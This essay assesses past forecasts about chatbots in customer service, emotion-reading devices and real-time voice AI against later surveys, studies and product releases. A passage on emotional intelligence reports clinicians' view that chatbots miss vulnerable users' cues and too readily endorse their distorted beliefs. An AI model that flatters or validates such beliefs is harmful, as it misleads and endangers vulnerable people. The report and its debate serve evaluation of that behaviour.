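Neither assistants nor task bots brought in the expected revenue. Amazon's Alexa, the most prominent assistant, made large losses. Grudin recalls three task bots that closed even though they suited their tasks perfectly and worked well. An airline withdrew its check-in assistant, which had the persona of a young woman, because users sent it so much sexual abuse. A bot for small businesses gained customers too slowly to pay its team. The third bot's team spent years trying to do without human helpers and then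 could not find a large enough market.

These cases suggest that better software alone would not have made the forecasts come true. They are anecdotes, though, and Grudin acknowledges that companies rarely discuss their failed bots and that platform owners control the adoption figures.

### Verdicts on the forecasts for 2020 to 2022

The forecast that chatbots would power 85% of customer service interactions in 2022 is the easiest to judge. Gartner (2023) surveyed 497 customers between December 2022 and February 2023, and only 8% had used a chatbot in their most recent customer service interaction. This measure favours the forecast because it counts any use of a chatbot, however small, but the forecast was still about ten times too high. Using a narrower measure, Gartner (2022) estimated in August 2022 that AI automated 1.6% of contact-centre interactions, and predicted that this would rise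 to 10% by 2026.

Judging the forecast about new enterprise applications requires some inference, because the available surveys count organisations, not applications. Gartner (2018) found that less than 4% of organisations had deployed a chatbot or other conversational interface, while 38% were planning or experimenting with one. If all of them had deployed one by 2020, about 42% of organisations would have had one. For the forecast to hold, that group would have had to build at least 80% of all new enterprise applications and put a chatbot in nearly every one. Other organisations could have started later, but the forecast almost certainly failed.

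Gartner (2019) reported the closest evidence on the spending forecast, a survey of enterprises that had built at least three types of application besides web apps. Of these, 91% had built mobile apps and 60% had built chatbots. This makes it unlikely that most enterprises were about to spend more on chatbots than on mobile apps, but the survey did not measure spending. The forecast also covered "bots", which could include automation software that never converses.

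Forecasts of how many organisations would merely have a chatbot did much better. In early 2022, 54% of 50 respondents to a customer service survey by Gartner (2022) were using a chatbot or something similar. Even allowing for the small sample, that is well above the 25% forecast for 2020.

| Forecast | Nearest evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of new enterprise applications use chatbots by 2020 | Under 4% of organisations had a conversational interface in 2018 | Not met (inferred) |
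| 55% of large enterprises have a working bot in 2020 | 60% of a select group had built chatbots, reported in 2019 | Cannot be scored, but plausible |
| 25% of service operations use chatbots by 2020 | 54% of 50 respondents in early 2022 | Met, on time or slightly late |
| Most enterprises put "chatbots first" by 2021 | No agreed measure | Cannot be scored |
| Over half of enterprises spend more on bots than on mobile apps by 2021 | 91% of a select group had built mobile apps and 60% chatbots | Cannot be scored, but probably wrong |
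| Chatbots power 85% of service interactions by 2022 | 8% of customers used one in their latest interaction | Not met |

Gartner predicted fairly well how widely companies would install chatbots, but it was badly wrong about how much work the chatbots would do. Installing a chatbot is mostly a matter of paying for one.

### Were the forecasts only early?

Language models have solved some of the problems that made M fail, so perhaps the forecasts were right except for their dates. The best evidence comes from Salesforce. The trade journalist Floyd March (2025) reported in *Salesforce Resolves 85% of Its Customer Queries with Agentforce* that the company's own AI was resolving 85% of its customers' queries without a person, in a service that handled over 30,000 conversations a week. Gartner forecast the same percentage for 2022, and resolving a query is a higher standard than "powering" an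 interaction. But the figure comes from a single company and describes customer service software that it sells.

The figures for customer service as a whole are much lower. Salesforce surveyed 6,500 service professionals in 40 countries between April and June 2025. Respondents estimated that AI handled 30% of cases and expected it to handle 50% by 2027. If the share kept rising at the projected rate of about ten percentage points a year, it would reach 85% around 2030 or 2031, eight or nine years later than the five-year forecast had predicted.

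However, when Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March 2026, it found no statistically significant change since 2022 in their use of company chatbots. Customers were about three times as likely to take a service problem to an outside AI tool as to a company chatbot, and their use of outside tools had nearly doubled in a year. If customers still use company chatbots in about 8% of service interactions, they would use outside tools in about 24%, and the two together would cover at most about a third. This estimate is rough because the two surveys may have asked different questions.

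Part of the gap between staff and customers probably comes from what each group counts. AI can sort an email or draft an employee's reply without the customer noticing. Definitions vary within the industry too. In Roland Berger's *Customer service in the age of AI* (2026), the share of respondents who reported using AI in customer service fell from about 95% to 54% in a year. The consultancy attributes the fall mainly to a stricter definition of AI, though some companies had also dropped projects. Only 17% of operations used AI that handled service from end to end. The share of respondents who believed technology could take over most requests also fell, from 40% to 22%.

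There is some merit in calling the forecasts early, since chatbots do handle more service problems than in 2016, and some companies may already be near 85%. But the forecasts included dates because executives had budgets to plan. A company that built a bot in 2016 and closed it in 2018 gained nothing from language models that arrived years later. The forecasters also did not predict how the technology would change. Facebook planned to add exceptions to M one at a time, and that plan failed.

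### Job cuts, rehiring and the forecasts for 2027 to 2029

Cuts to customer-service staff have also lagged behind plans. In Gartner's *Customer Service and Support Leaders Must Prioritize Blending Human Strengths with AI* (2025), over 80% of organisations expected to reduce their number of human agents within 18 months, a period that runs into 2027. In October 2025, 20% of service leaders had cut agents because of AI (Gartner, 2026). By the following summer the figure was 21%, according to a new Gartner survey of 275 leaders reported in Gibson's *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (2026). Those that had made cuts had lost about a sixth of their workforce on average. Hiring freezes were more common, at 45%, so the number of jobs may fall further without layoffs.

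Some employers have already changed their minds about replacing staff with bots. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot. The employees' union objected that calls were increasing and the bank was offering overtime to handle them. In August the bank apologised, conceded that the jobs were still needed and reversed the cuts.

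Gartner now has a forecast about such reversals, along with several others on customer service that are still open:

- By 2027, chatbots will be the main service channel for about a quarter of organisations (made in July 2022).
- By 2027, half of the organisations that expected to cut their service workforce significantly will abandon the plan (Gartner (2025)).
- By 2027, half of the companies that attributed job cuts to AI will rehire people for similar work under different job titles (made in February 2026).
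- By 2028, no Fortune 500 company will have fully eliminated human customer service (Gartner (2025)).
- By 2029, AI will resolve 80% of common customer service issues without a person, which will cut operating costs by 30% (Gartner (2025)).
- By 2029, employers in all fields will rehire 30% of the people they dismissed and replaced with AI (Gartner (2026)).

The February 2026 forecast about rehiring looks plausible. In the survey Gibson reported, 7% of all leaders had rehired after earlier cuts and another 11% planned to within 18 months. If all these leaders are among the 21% who cut jobs because of AI, a third of that group has already rehired and about half plans to. The detail about job titles will make the forecast harder to check, because someone will have to decide which new jobs are really the old ones. "By 2027" could also mean either the start or the end of the year.

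The Fortune 500 forecast is clear but not very informative. It would be wrong only if a company removed all its human agents, and 95% of the service leaders in a Gartner poll planned to keep some.

The 80% forecast resembles the old 85% one with a later date, although "resolve" is a much better test than "power". Its weak point is that "common" is undefined. In Gartner's survey of 2022–23, customers who used a chatbot at some stage resolved 58% of returns and cancellations but only 17% of billing disputes. The 80% target is therefore achievable if common issues are mainly returns, but much harder to meet if they include billing disputes. Gartner would need to publish a list of common issues before 2029 for the result to mean much.

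### What the forecasters had to sell

Platform owners stood to gain from each company that built a bot, whether or not the bot satisfied customers. Grudin compares them to the shopkeepers of a gold rush, who often did better than the miners. Business Insider's 2017 forecast that chatbots would be nearly ubiquitous within three to five years came from "experts" who included managers at Salesforce and Facebook, both of which ran chatbot platforms. The academics whom Knowledge at Wharton interviewed in 2016 had no bots to sell and were more cautious. Paul Schoemaker called chatbots "still unproven", and Rahul Kapoor warned executives against expecting a new technology's market to grow quickly. They gave no dates, so their accuracy can't be compared with Gartner's.

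Companies selling customer service AI have since earned revenue from it, but their customers have yet to see comparable gains. TechRadar's *Salesforce AI agent platform hasn't delivered meaningful growth two years after launch* put the annual value of Agentforce, Salesforce's AI service platform, at about $1.2 billion in August 2026, but reported that customers were still unsure how to benefit. Salesforce (2026) had agreed in June to buy Fin, a maker of customer service AI, for about $3.6 billion. Gibson (2026), in *AI ROI falls short for customer service*, reported that only 4% of customer service organisations had achieved the return they expected from AI.

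Gartner's position is less simple, because it advises both the companies that buy technology and the companies that sell it. Its press releases advertise research that clients pay for, and a striking number with a date attracts attention. Gartner's *Chatbots Will Appeal to Modern Workers* predicted that 70% of white-collar workers would use conversational platforms daily by 2022, and also reported that client interest in chatbots had risen by more than 160% in 2018. Sceptical forecasts, such as Gartner's recent ones of abandoned plans and rehiring, can also attract clients, because a company that fears an expensive mistake needs advice as much as one that fears being left behind. Gartner deserves credit for publishing the surveys that show how far its earlier forecasts missed, but it has been less forthcoming about the connection between the two. Its July 2022 press release announcing a new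 five-year chatbot forecast did not mention that the 85% forecast was due that year.

The same caution applies to consultancies' figures about the present. Bain's *AI is Dialing Up Results at Contact Centers* (2026) reports that 76% of the 50 companies surveyed met or exceeded their expected return. In Roland Berger's study, 95% of AI users said the impact had met or exceeded expectations. Gartner's 4% comes from the same year. Differences in the surveys' samples and questions may explain some of the gap, but all three firms sell advice on the subject. Bain credits the good results to companies with a clear roadmap, and Gartner recommends applying AI "more strategically" to improve the poor ones.

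## The forecast that devices would read emotions by 2022

In January 2018, three months after its forecast about spending on bots, Gartner (2018) predicted that by 2022 personal devices, including phones, watches and cars, would "know more about an individual's emotional state" than the person's own family. Roberta Cozza, a research director at the firm, said prototypes and commercial products already existed. The devices would analyse facial expressions, tone of voice and patterns of behaviour, and respond to their owner's mood.

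Companies that sold emotion software had made similar claims without giving a date. In 2016 McManus, the Affectiva marketing manager, wrote that chatbots had a high IQ but a low EQ, and proposed emotion sensing as part of the remedy. McManus predicted that people would one day walk into a house that could detect how they felt, but admitted that the technology wasn't ready yet. Gartner gave a year and a point of comparison for the devices, so its forecast at least looks checkable.

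### A contest between a phone and a family

Gartner's press release did not explain how to measure whether a device recognizes a person's emotions better than their family does. Researchers could test this by recruiting a few hundred people whose phones or watches run the software and prompting them at random moments to record what they are feeling. At the same moments, the device and a relative who lives with the person would each make a guess. The device would pass the test if its guesses matched the person's own reports more often than the relative's did.

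The details of such a test could decide the winner. A test that covers the whole day favors a watch over a relative who is out at work, but one that covers only the moments when both are present favors the relative, who can remember the argument at breakfast. The labels matter too, since it is easier to tell pleasant feelings from unpleasant ones than to tell disappointment from shame. A companion app might win because its user confides in it, which would require no skill at reading emotion.

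Reading "know more" as "hold more data" would not make the forecast correct, because Gartner's claim was about emotional states. A watch records a heart rate that relatives cannot see, but a heart rate is not an emotional state.

### From a signal to a label

Programs that recognise emotion mostly learn from examples. Developers collect sentences, recordings or pictures, attach a label such as "angry" to each, and train a program to predict the label for new ones. Because the program learns to reproduce these labels, its usefulness depends on where they came from.

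A program that reads text, whether typed or transcribed from speech, can easily pick up an insult or a plain statement of feeling, but much emotion isn't expressed in words. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (Luo, Lu and Salam, 2026) cites earlier work in which keyword rules found only a small fraction of users' frustration. Many voice assistants have the same limitation because they pass only a transcript of the speech to the language model. Voice-native models, such as the GPT-4o that OpenAI demonstrated in 2024, process the sound itself.

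To read emotion from a voice, the program looks for patterns in features such as pitch, loudness and speed. It may output a category, or scores for arousal (how worked up the speaker is) and valence (how pleasant the feeling is). The emotion labels often come from acted recordings. *EmoHRNet* (2025) describes several of the standard collections, including RAVDESS, which has 7,356 files in which 24 professional actors perform eight emotions, each at a normal and a strong intensity. For EMOVO, an Italian collection, six actors spoke 14 sentences, and listeners recognised the intended emotion 80% of the time. This shows that the actors usually conveyed the emotions, but not whether they felt them.

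Many researchers describe facial expressions using a system of numbered muscle movements, such as lowering the brow or pulling up the corners of the lips. Software can detect these movements and then match the combination to an emotion, but it can make mistakes at either step. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a long review of the research on faces, reports that the best software agreed with human coders about 90% of the time on well-lit, posed pictures from an unfamiliar collection. In a 2017 contest with less tidy images, accuracy dropped below 83%. These figures measure only how well software detects the movements, so even a perfect score would not show that it can tell what a person felt.

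When recordings show ordinary life instead of acting, the labels usually come from onlookers, who can all agree and still be wrong. The psychologist Pamela Cole promised preschool children a reward, then gave them a wrapped present that contained something disappointing, such as broken sunglasses. In front of the adult who gave it to them, the children made themselves smile and said thank you. An onlooker who saw only the smile would probably label it "happy", and a program trained on that label would count as accurate for giving the same answer. Barrett and colleagues therefore advise readers of this research to replace the word "accuracy" with "agreement".

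No instrument can reliably determine what someone feels either. When people are angry, for instance, their skin's electrical conductance may rise, fall or stay the same. Scientists mostly ask people what they feel, although people can have an emotion without noticing it or lack the words for it. Comparing a phone's and a family's guesses with the person's own report would have the same weakness. It would still be a better test than agreement among strangers, because the person has more to go on than a face.

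### How much a face gives away

The review by Barrett and colleagues was the main scientific objection to the forecast before its 2022 deadline. They examined what they call the common view, that people can read six well-known emotions from facial expressions, such as anger from a scowl or happiness from a smile. For this to work, people would have to scowl most of the time when they are angry (reliability) and rarely when they are not (specificity), and both patterns would have to hold across situations and cultures (generalisability).

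The evidence that people reliably show their emotions on their faces was weak. A statistical summary of 76 studies, with 4,487 participants, found that people made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes on average, with averages for single emotions ranging from 11% to 35%. That is more often than chance, so faces do carry some information. But in two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 in one and 25 of 119 in the other produced the type of smile that psychologists associate with real happiness. All eight in the smaller study were interacting with someone when they smiled that way.

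Specificity was harder to judge, because most studies did not report how often people made the face without feeling the emotion. Suppose a phone checks its owner's face 1,000 times, and the owner is angry at 100 of those moments. If the owner scowls in 22% of the angry moments, the phone detects 22 angry scowls. If the owner also scowls in 5% of the other 900 moments, because of concentration or bright sunlight, it detects 45 more. The phone would miss 78 of the 100 angry moments, and about two-thirds of the scowls it detected would not mean anger.

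The common view also held up poorly outside Western cultures. Trobriand Islanders, in the South Pacific, consistently read the wide-eyed, gasping face that Western psychologists call fear as a threat. Even in Western samples, agreement depended partly on the answers people could choose from. People who must pick one of six emotion words for a scowl tend to pick anger, but given other options they also call it "determined" or "puzzled". *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) found similar results with photographs of actors who had posed in response to detailed scenarios. Only 3 of 13 emotions (fear, happiness and surprise) had a moderately consistent and distinctive face, and people's ratings changed when they could also read the scenario.

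Some later evidence is more favourable to face-reading. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, published in 2024, analysed 45,231 videos of people in North America, Europe and Japan reacting to short clips. Facial movements predicted at least 12 dimensions of what the participants said they had felt. The study was much larger than most in the 2019 review and used people's own reports instead of onlookers' guesses. But it also found very large differences between individuals, and an average result from thousands of videos may be little help in telling what one person feels at one moment.

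Barrett and colleagues concluded that emotion software detects facial movements, not emotions, and that reading feelings from the face alone is "at best incomplete". But they advised researchers to follow individuals closely across many situations and to combine the face with voice, posture and bodily signals, which is close to what Gartner expected personal devices to do. The review is strong evidence against reading feelings from faces, which was the product on sale at the time, but weaker evidence against a device that learns the habits of one owner. The main problem for that idea in 2019 was time, because the research that would support it had barely started and the forecast had three years left.

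### Microsoft's withdrawal and the verdict for 2022

In 2018, Microsoft was among the companies selling software meant to read emotions from faces. Its website then described emotions such as contempt and fear as "universally communicated with particular facial expressions", in a passage that Barrett and colleagues quote. Gartner's forecast fell due in 2022. In June of that year, Microsoft announced in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that its Face service would stop inferring emotional states, along with gender, age and several other attributes. New customers lost access on 21 June 2022, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using the feature.

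The company gave three reasons specific to emotion: the technology raised privacy concerns, there was no agreed definition of "emotions", and the link between expression and feeling couldn't be generalised across uses, regions and groups of people. It also worried that customers could use such inferences to stereotype people or unfairly refuse them services. It kept the technology for some accessibility tools, including its app Seeing AI, so the withdrawal doesn't prove that the software was useless. The withdrawal also covered only faces. Still, a large vendor gave up a product it was already selling, partly for the same scientific reason that Barrett and colleagues had given three years earlier.

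Gartner's forecast cannot be scored as worded. The most reasonable testable version is that by the end of 2022 ordinary phones and watches would infer their owners' feelings at least as well as a close relative could. The verdict on that version is "not met", because no product on sale in 2022 had shown this ability. More recent systems still have trouble reading emotions as well as strangers do, let alone relatives.

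### High marks in written tests

Language models have since done very well on a different task, answering emotional intelligence tests. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five tests that psychologists had designed for people. The models included ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, which newer models have since surpassed. Each model took each test ten times, in December 2024 and January 2025. The human scores came from the designers' original trials of the tests, mostly on students.

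| Test | Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | Choose the most effective action for someone in a bad situation | 52% | 78% |
| STEU | Name the likely emotion, or its likely cause | 60% | 78% |
| GEMOK-Blends | Identify two emotions in a longer story | 67% | 85% |
| GECo Regulation | Choose helpful ways to think about your own setback at work | 56% | 86% |
| GECo Management | Choose how to handle a colleague's or client's emotion | 45% | 75% |

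The models averaged 81% and the people 56%. In a typical STEU question, an unpleasant supervisor is leaving Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker must choose whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The right answer, presumably relief, follows from a theory about which circumstances produce which emotions. For STEM, experts chose the right answers. Neither set of answers was checked against real people in these situations, so a high score means that the model agrees with psychologists about how people usually feel and what usually helps.

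The models may have memorised the tests, since the questions for three of the five are available online, but two findings count against this as the full explanation. The models' lead was at least as large on GECo Regulation, whose questions are copyrighted and do not appear in the paper, as on the three tests with public questions. Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests, and raters found that 88% of the new scenarios did not closely resemble any original.

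They then gave both versions to 467 people, who found them equally hard on average, though the results for individual tests differed widely. People scored 93% on ChatGPT's version of STEM and 69% on the original, but 47% on ChatGPT's version of GEMOK-Blends and 68% on the original. ChatGPT-4 could evidently write plausible questions about emotions but could not judge how hard people would find them.

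These results are good evidence that language models encode a great deal of knowledge about emotions, but weak evidence that they can read a person's emotions, because whoever wrote each question has already noticed everything relevant and put it into words.

### Voices and videos

Schlegel and colleagues cite a 2018 article for the claim that software can recognise emotion from video, audio and text as accurately as people can. Recent tests on voices are less favourable to the software. The most useful is Luo and colleagues' test, published in November 2026, because people and models judged the same recordings.

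The researchers took 353 questions on subjects such as science and mathematics and had a speech synthesiser read four versions of each, combining neutral or frustrated wording with a neutral or frustrated voice. They asked eight voice-native models, including Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, to ignore the words and say whether the voice was neutral or frustrated. Ten people did the same for 100 fifteen-second excerpts, all with neutral wording.

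The people were right 65.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models were right 48% to 50% of the time on the same excerpts, and they labeled almost every voice neutral. However, seven of the eight detected strong anger, performed by actors, in 73% to 100% of recordings. They also detected frustration in 40% to 75% of the questions that had frustrated wording but a neutral voice, even though they were supposed to disregard the words.

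Luo and colleagues could examine the internal workings of two of the models, which their developers have released for anyone to run. A simple statistical classifier, applied to the stage that first processes the sound, could tell the frustrated recording from the neutral one in 67% to 69% of pairs. At the stage where the models gave their answers, this had fallen to 61% in one and to about chance in the other. So the sound of frustration reached the models but had little effect on their output. That is fairly encouraging for forecasts of progress, because teaching a model to use information it already has seems more likely to need further training than a new idea, but the evidence comes from only two small models.

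The comparison with people has limits. The frustration was mild and the language was English. The voices were synthetic, so an answer counted as correct if it matched the instruction the researchers gave the synthesiser. None of the eight models came from OpenAI or Anthropic. The human score is also low, and relatives would presumably do better than strangers because they know how the person normally sounds.

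Other studies suggest that high published scores can come from easy tests. *EmoFormer*, a speech-emotion system, had a reported accuracy of 83% on one collection of recordings. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) got a similar figure, 80%, by splitting the recordings at random, which puts the same speakers in both the training set and the test. When the test included only unfamiliar speakers, accuracy fell to about 50%. Another system's accuracy fell less, from a reported 86% on four emotions to 81% with unfamiliar speakers, but it fell sharply when the test covered all seven emotions in the collection.

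A personal device would hear the same speaker every day, so the easier test is somewhat relevant to Gartner's forecast. But the program in that test had learned from recordings labeled with the correct emotion. To get such labels, a phone would need its owner to keep reporting how they felt, at least for a while.

Emotions are harder to recognize in real conversations than in acted ones. *Benchmarking Open-Source Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Mandarin Spine Clinic Consultations* (2026) tested three programs on recordings of 65 patients and family members. The best two matched the human label for 40 of the 65, or 61.5%. The paper also gives them a score of 87.2%, which treats each of the six emotions as a separate yes-or-no question. A program that labels an anxious patient "sad" is then wrong about anxiety and sadness but gets credit for ruling out the other four.

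Video gives a program more information. In *E³mo-Bench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 70% at judging the emotion that people expressed in single clips, but no model exceeded 55% when comparing two clips. *Pioneering Multimodal Emotion Recognition in the Era of Large Models* (2025) let models name any emotion instead of choosing from a short list. Sound alone again produced the lowest score, about 47%, compared with about 55% for text alone and 56% for video alone.

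General-purpose models may not be the best available, either. *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, found that commercial models consistently did worse than small specialist programs on the older collections but were competitive on newer tests designed for language models. Some language models matched or beat the specialist programs after extra training on emotion.

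Scores near 100% are also unrealistic because the people who supply the labels disagree. For *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026), raters judged whether a speaker's words and voice matched. Their agreement was 0.42 on one collection and 0.45 on another, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the clinic study, agreement was lowest for the rare emotions, which the programs also failed to recognise. Rare emotions are often the ones that matter, such as distress, which most people who talk to a chatbot don't feel. *VocalAffectBench* (2026) uses equal numbers of clips for each of seven emotions and includes a warning that this balance doesn't reflect real conversations.

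On this evidence, Gartner's forecast has still not come true, even with four more years. Software can recognise strong emotion in a voice and is quite good at recognising it in words, but it has not yet been shown to pick up the mild irritation that a family hears at once.

### Noticing distress in a conversation

In a written test, somebody has already decided that there is an emotion to discuss, described the situation fairly and listed the possible answers. A chatbot in conversation gets none of this help. Suppose a user who has just lost a job asks for help finding a cheaper flat, says everything is fine, and mentions twenty minutes later that they haven't been sleeping. To perceive the emotion, the chatbot has to connect these remarks and suspect that "fine" is untrue before the user states the problem. It also has to decide whether to say anything.

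Frances and Ruffalo, clinicians who both hold academic posts in psychiatry, have made a broader version of this criticism. In Psychiatric Times' *How Can We Make Supersmart Chatbots More Emotionally Intelligent?* (2026), they accept that chatbots beat people on tests of emotional intelligence, but argue that the tests measure knowledge about emotions, not behaviour in a relationship over time. In their view, chatbots often miss or misread cues from vulnerable people and then agree too readily with what those people say. A good therapist accepts that a patient feels persecuted while gently questioning whether anyone is persecuting them, whereas a chatbot, according to Frances and Ruffalo, frequently endorses both the feeling and the belief.

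These are separate faults, and only the missed cues bear directly on Gartner's forecast, which was about perception. A chatbot that recognises despair and then agrees that life is hopeless would be more dangerous than one that noticed nothing, but it would still count as a success for the forecast.

In a partial reply, Schlegel and colleagues point out that people don't always use the emotional skills they have, because they get tired, distracted or moody, whereas a model can apply its knowledge consistently. They also argue that a chatbot can help users feel heard without feeling anything itself. As evidence of what such systems can do in general, they cite a study in which raters preferred ChatGPT's answers to patients' questions in an online forum to doctors' answers, for both quality and empathy. But those were written answers to written questions, the format that suits chatbots best.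 Schlegel and colleagues acknowledge that real conversations are often ambiguous or incomplete and that most studies look at single prompts, so the two sides disagree more about how reassuring the evidence is than about the evidence itself.

Frances and Ruffalo propose a test that could narrow the disagreement. Chatbots and human clinicians would both talk to stand-ins for patients with realistic problems, and experienced therapists would rate the conversations without knowing which ones involved chatbots. To pass, a chatbot would have to do at least as well as the clinicians, especially at knowing when not to agree. They expect current chatbots to "fail decisively", a forecast with a much clearer criterion than Gartner's.

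### The European ban

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies regardless of a system's accuracy, and companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act's preamble justifies the ban partly by the technology's limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, the same three failings that Barrett and colleagues listed in 2019.

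The European Commission's guidelines apply the ban only to inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so it does not cover software that judges mood from written text alone. The ban prevents a call centre from using voice analysis to track its employees' emotions, but not its customers'. Other rules in the Act still apply outside work and education, including a duty to tell people that an emotion recognition system is being used on them.

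Forecasts of deployment therefore have to specify a place and a setting. A prediction that most large employers will monitor their staff's emotions by 2030 can come true in Europe only if the law changes or many employers break it. If the prediction fails there, that will be little evidence of what the software can do. The European ban may also affect sales elsewhere, because a company that sells one product worldwide may find it simpler to leave the feature out.

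The ban does not explain why the 2018 forecast was wrong. It took effect more than two years after the end of 2022, and it does not cover phones or watches that people use for themselves at home.

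## Forecasts of real-time spoken conversation

Several forecasters also gave dates for machines that would hold spoken conversations.

In March 2015 Hossein Eslambolchi, head of the company Cyberflow Analytics, forecast how machines would use human language "over the next 5 years", or by 2020. His World Economic Forum article, *When will we be able to have a conversation with a computer?*, divides conversation into parts, including recognising speech, understanding it, keeping track of context and speaking a reply. He did not specify which parts would work by 2020, but he expected systems based on the meaning of words to deliver "the long-awaited conversational interface", which he thought the dominant statistical methods in AI were holding back. He also quoted Alex Lebrun, a co-founder of the speech company Wit.ai, who doubted that any one company would ever supply a complete solution.

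Tuffley made a looser forecast for the same website in May 2016, in *This is the future of your personal digital assistant*. He imagined an assistant that would speak naturally, infer its owner's mood from voice and body language, and move with the owner from the home office to the car. He wrote that "in five or ten years" people would rely on such assistants and wonder how they had managed without them, which puts the forecast between 2021 and 2026. He did not say how to measure that reliance.

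*Chatter Bots*, an article by Lauria in the magazine of the consulting firm Korn Ferry, gave a shorter timeline for voice bots in customer service. It dates from about 2022, since it mentions Google's recent dismissal of an engineer who believed that the chatbot LaMDA had feelings. It cited unnamed experts who predicted that within three to five years voice bots would replace typing into a box and become the dominant form of customer service at most organisations. The article rated voice bots four stars out of five for usefulness and none for adoption.

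The shortest forecast was for one year ahead. In September 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, whose company then offered a chatbot called Pi, told MIT Technology Review that the next phase of AI would be interactive. He said people would talk to their AI instead of clicking and typing, and could give it a general goal to pursue with the tools it had. DW's *Interactive AI to break onto the scene in 2024* (2023) reported that he expected this kind of AI to become noticeable in 2024, while other commentators thought true interactivity was several years away.

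### What a fifth of a second requires

When one person stops talking, the next usually starts about 200 milliseconds later. Nobody can hear a question, think of an answer and begin speaking that quickly. According to the website Live in the Future, listeners predict where a sentence will end and begin preparing their reply about 600 milliseconds before it does. This gives them about 800 milliseconds to prepare, so a machine that waits for silence has to do the same work in about 200 milliseconds to reply as quickly.

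Waiting for silence causes another problem, because people also pause in the middle of a sentence, as when a caller says "I'd like to fly on the, um". Older voice systems used a small program called a turn detector to judge whether the speaker had finished. Uberti and Malkani (2026), two OpenAI engineers, explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that the user gets cut off if the detector guesses too soon, and the reply feels sluggish if it guesses too late. Lengthening the wait to prevent interruptions makes every reply slower.

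People also make small sounds while listening, such as "mhmm", to show that they are following. They will do this with a machine too, and it shouldn't treat the sound as a new question. It should stop at once if the user says "no, wait", but keep talking if the speech comes from a television or another person nearby. A program can't do all of this unless it can listen while it speaks.

People who can see each other also use visual cues to tell when to speak. *VideoFDB*, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) from the chipmaker NVIDIA for systems that converse by video, gives the example of a speaker who pauses mid-sentence, looks away and raises their head. An audio-only program may mistake the pause for its turn to speak, but anyone watching can see that the person is still thinking.

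### From a chain of three models to one

ChatGPT's first voice mode chained three models, according to OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024). One transcribed the user's speech, a language model wrote a reply, and a third read it aloud. Replies took 2.8 seconds on average with GPT-3.5 as the language model and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. The language model received only a transcript, without background noise or any sign that several people were speaking, and it couldn't produce laughter or singing.

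A speech-to-speech (or voice-native) model replaces all three. The table adds up plausible delays for a fast system of each kind. The delay for the language model in the chain is the range that Call Centre Helper's *The Sub-Second Shortlist* reported in June 2026 for GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, with and without priority service. The 320 milliseconds for the speech-to-speech model is OpenAI's average for GPT-4o. The other figures are round numbers for illustration.

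| Stage | Chain of three models | Speech-to-speech model |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting to be sure the user has finished | 500 ms | 500 ms |
| Turning speech into text | 200 ms | none |
| Producing the start of a reply | 657–996 ms | 320 ms |
| Turning text into speech | 200 ms | none |
| Network and playback | 200 ms | 200 ms |
| Total | about 1.8–2.1 s | about 1.0 s |

On these assumptions, a single model roughly halves the delay. But about half of the remaining delay is the wait for silence, which a faster model can't shorten.

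Difficult questions add a further delay. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports that GPT-Realtime-2, a later speech-to-speech model from OpenAI, took 1.12 seconds to start speaking at its minimal reasoning setting and 2.33 seconds at a high one. It scored 71.8% on a test of spoken reasoning questions at the minimal setting and 96.6% at the high one, so developers who used it had to choose between faster replies and better reasoning.

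### The GPT-4o demonstration and the wait for it

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 with videos that ran at normal speed. *ChatGPT is now better than ever at faking human emotion and behaviour* (Scharth, 2024) describes demonstrations in which the model talked almost without delay, told jokes, giggled, flirted, sang and commented on what a camera showed. OpenAI put the model's response time at 232 milliseconds at best and 320 on average, similar to a person's.

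The version available to the public that day handled only text and images. OpenAI promised paying subscribers an early version of the new voice mode "in the coming weeks". Willison (2024) pointed out in *ChatGPT in “4o” mode is not running the new features yet* that users who chose GPT-4o and pressed the existing voice button in ChatGPT's app still got the old voice mode. OpenAI added a notice to its iPhone app the next day.

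In June the company postponed the test by a month. Its statement, which VentureBeat's *OpenAI delays release of new ChatGPT Voice Mode* (2024) reproduces, said that the model needed to get better at detecting and refusing certain content, and that the company was still preparing to serve millions of people without slowing the replies. It planned to give all Plus subscribers access in the fall. The features then arrived in stages:

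- **30 July:** news outlets reported that a small group had begun testing the voice mode.
- **24 September:** OpenAI began giving it to all Plus and Team subscribers, except in the European Union, the United Kingdom and four other European countries, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of Advanced Voice to All Plus and Team Subscribers*.
- **22 October:** Plus subscribers in the European Union got access.
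- **12 December:** live video and screen sharing began to reach subscribers, as Digital Trends' *OpenAI adds video analysis and screen sharing to Advanced Voice Mode* (2024) reported.

OpenAI planned to start testing its voice mode in late June, but the test began about a month later. It met its revised dates for both the test and the wider release, which reached most subscribers in the first days of autumn. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode now available in the EU* (2024) noted in September that many of the features demonstrated in May were still missing, and live video arrived seven months after the demonstration. Four rivals added video chat between March and June 2025, according to *Make a Video Call with LLM* (2025): Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok, ByteDance's Doubao and Tencent's Yuanbao.

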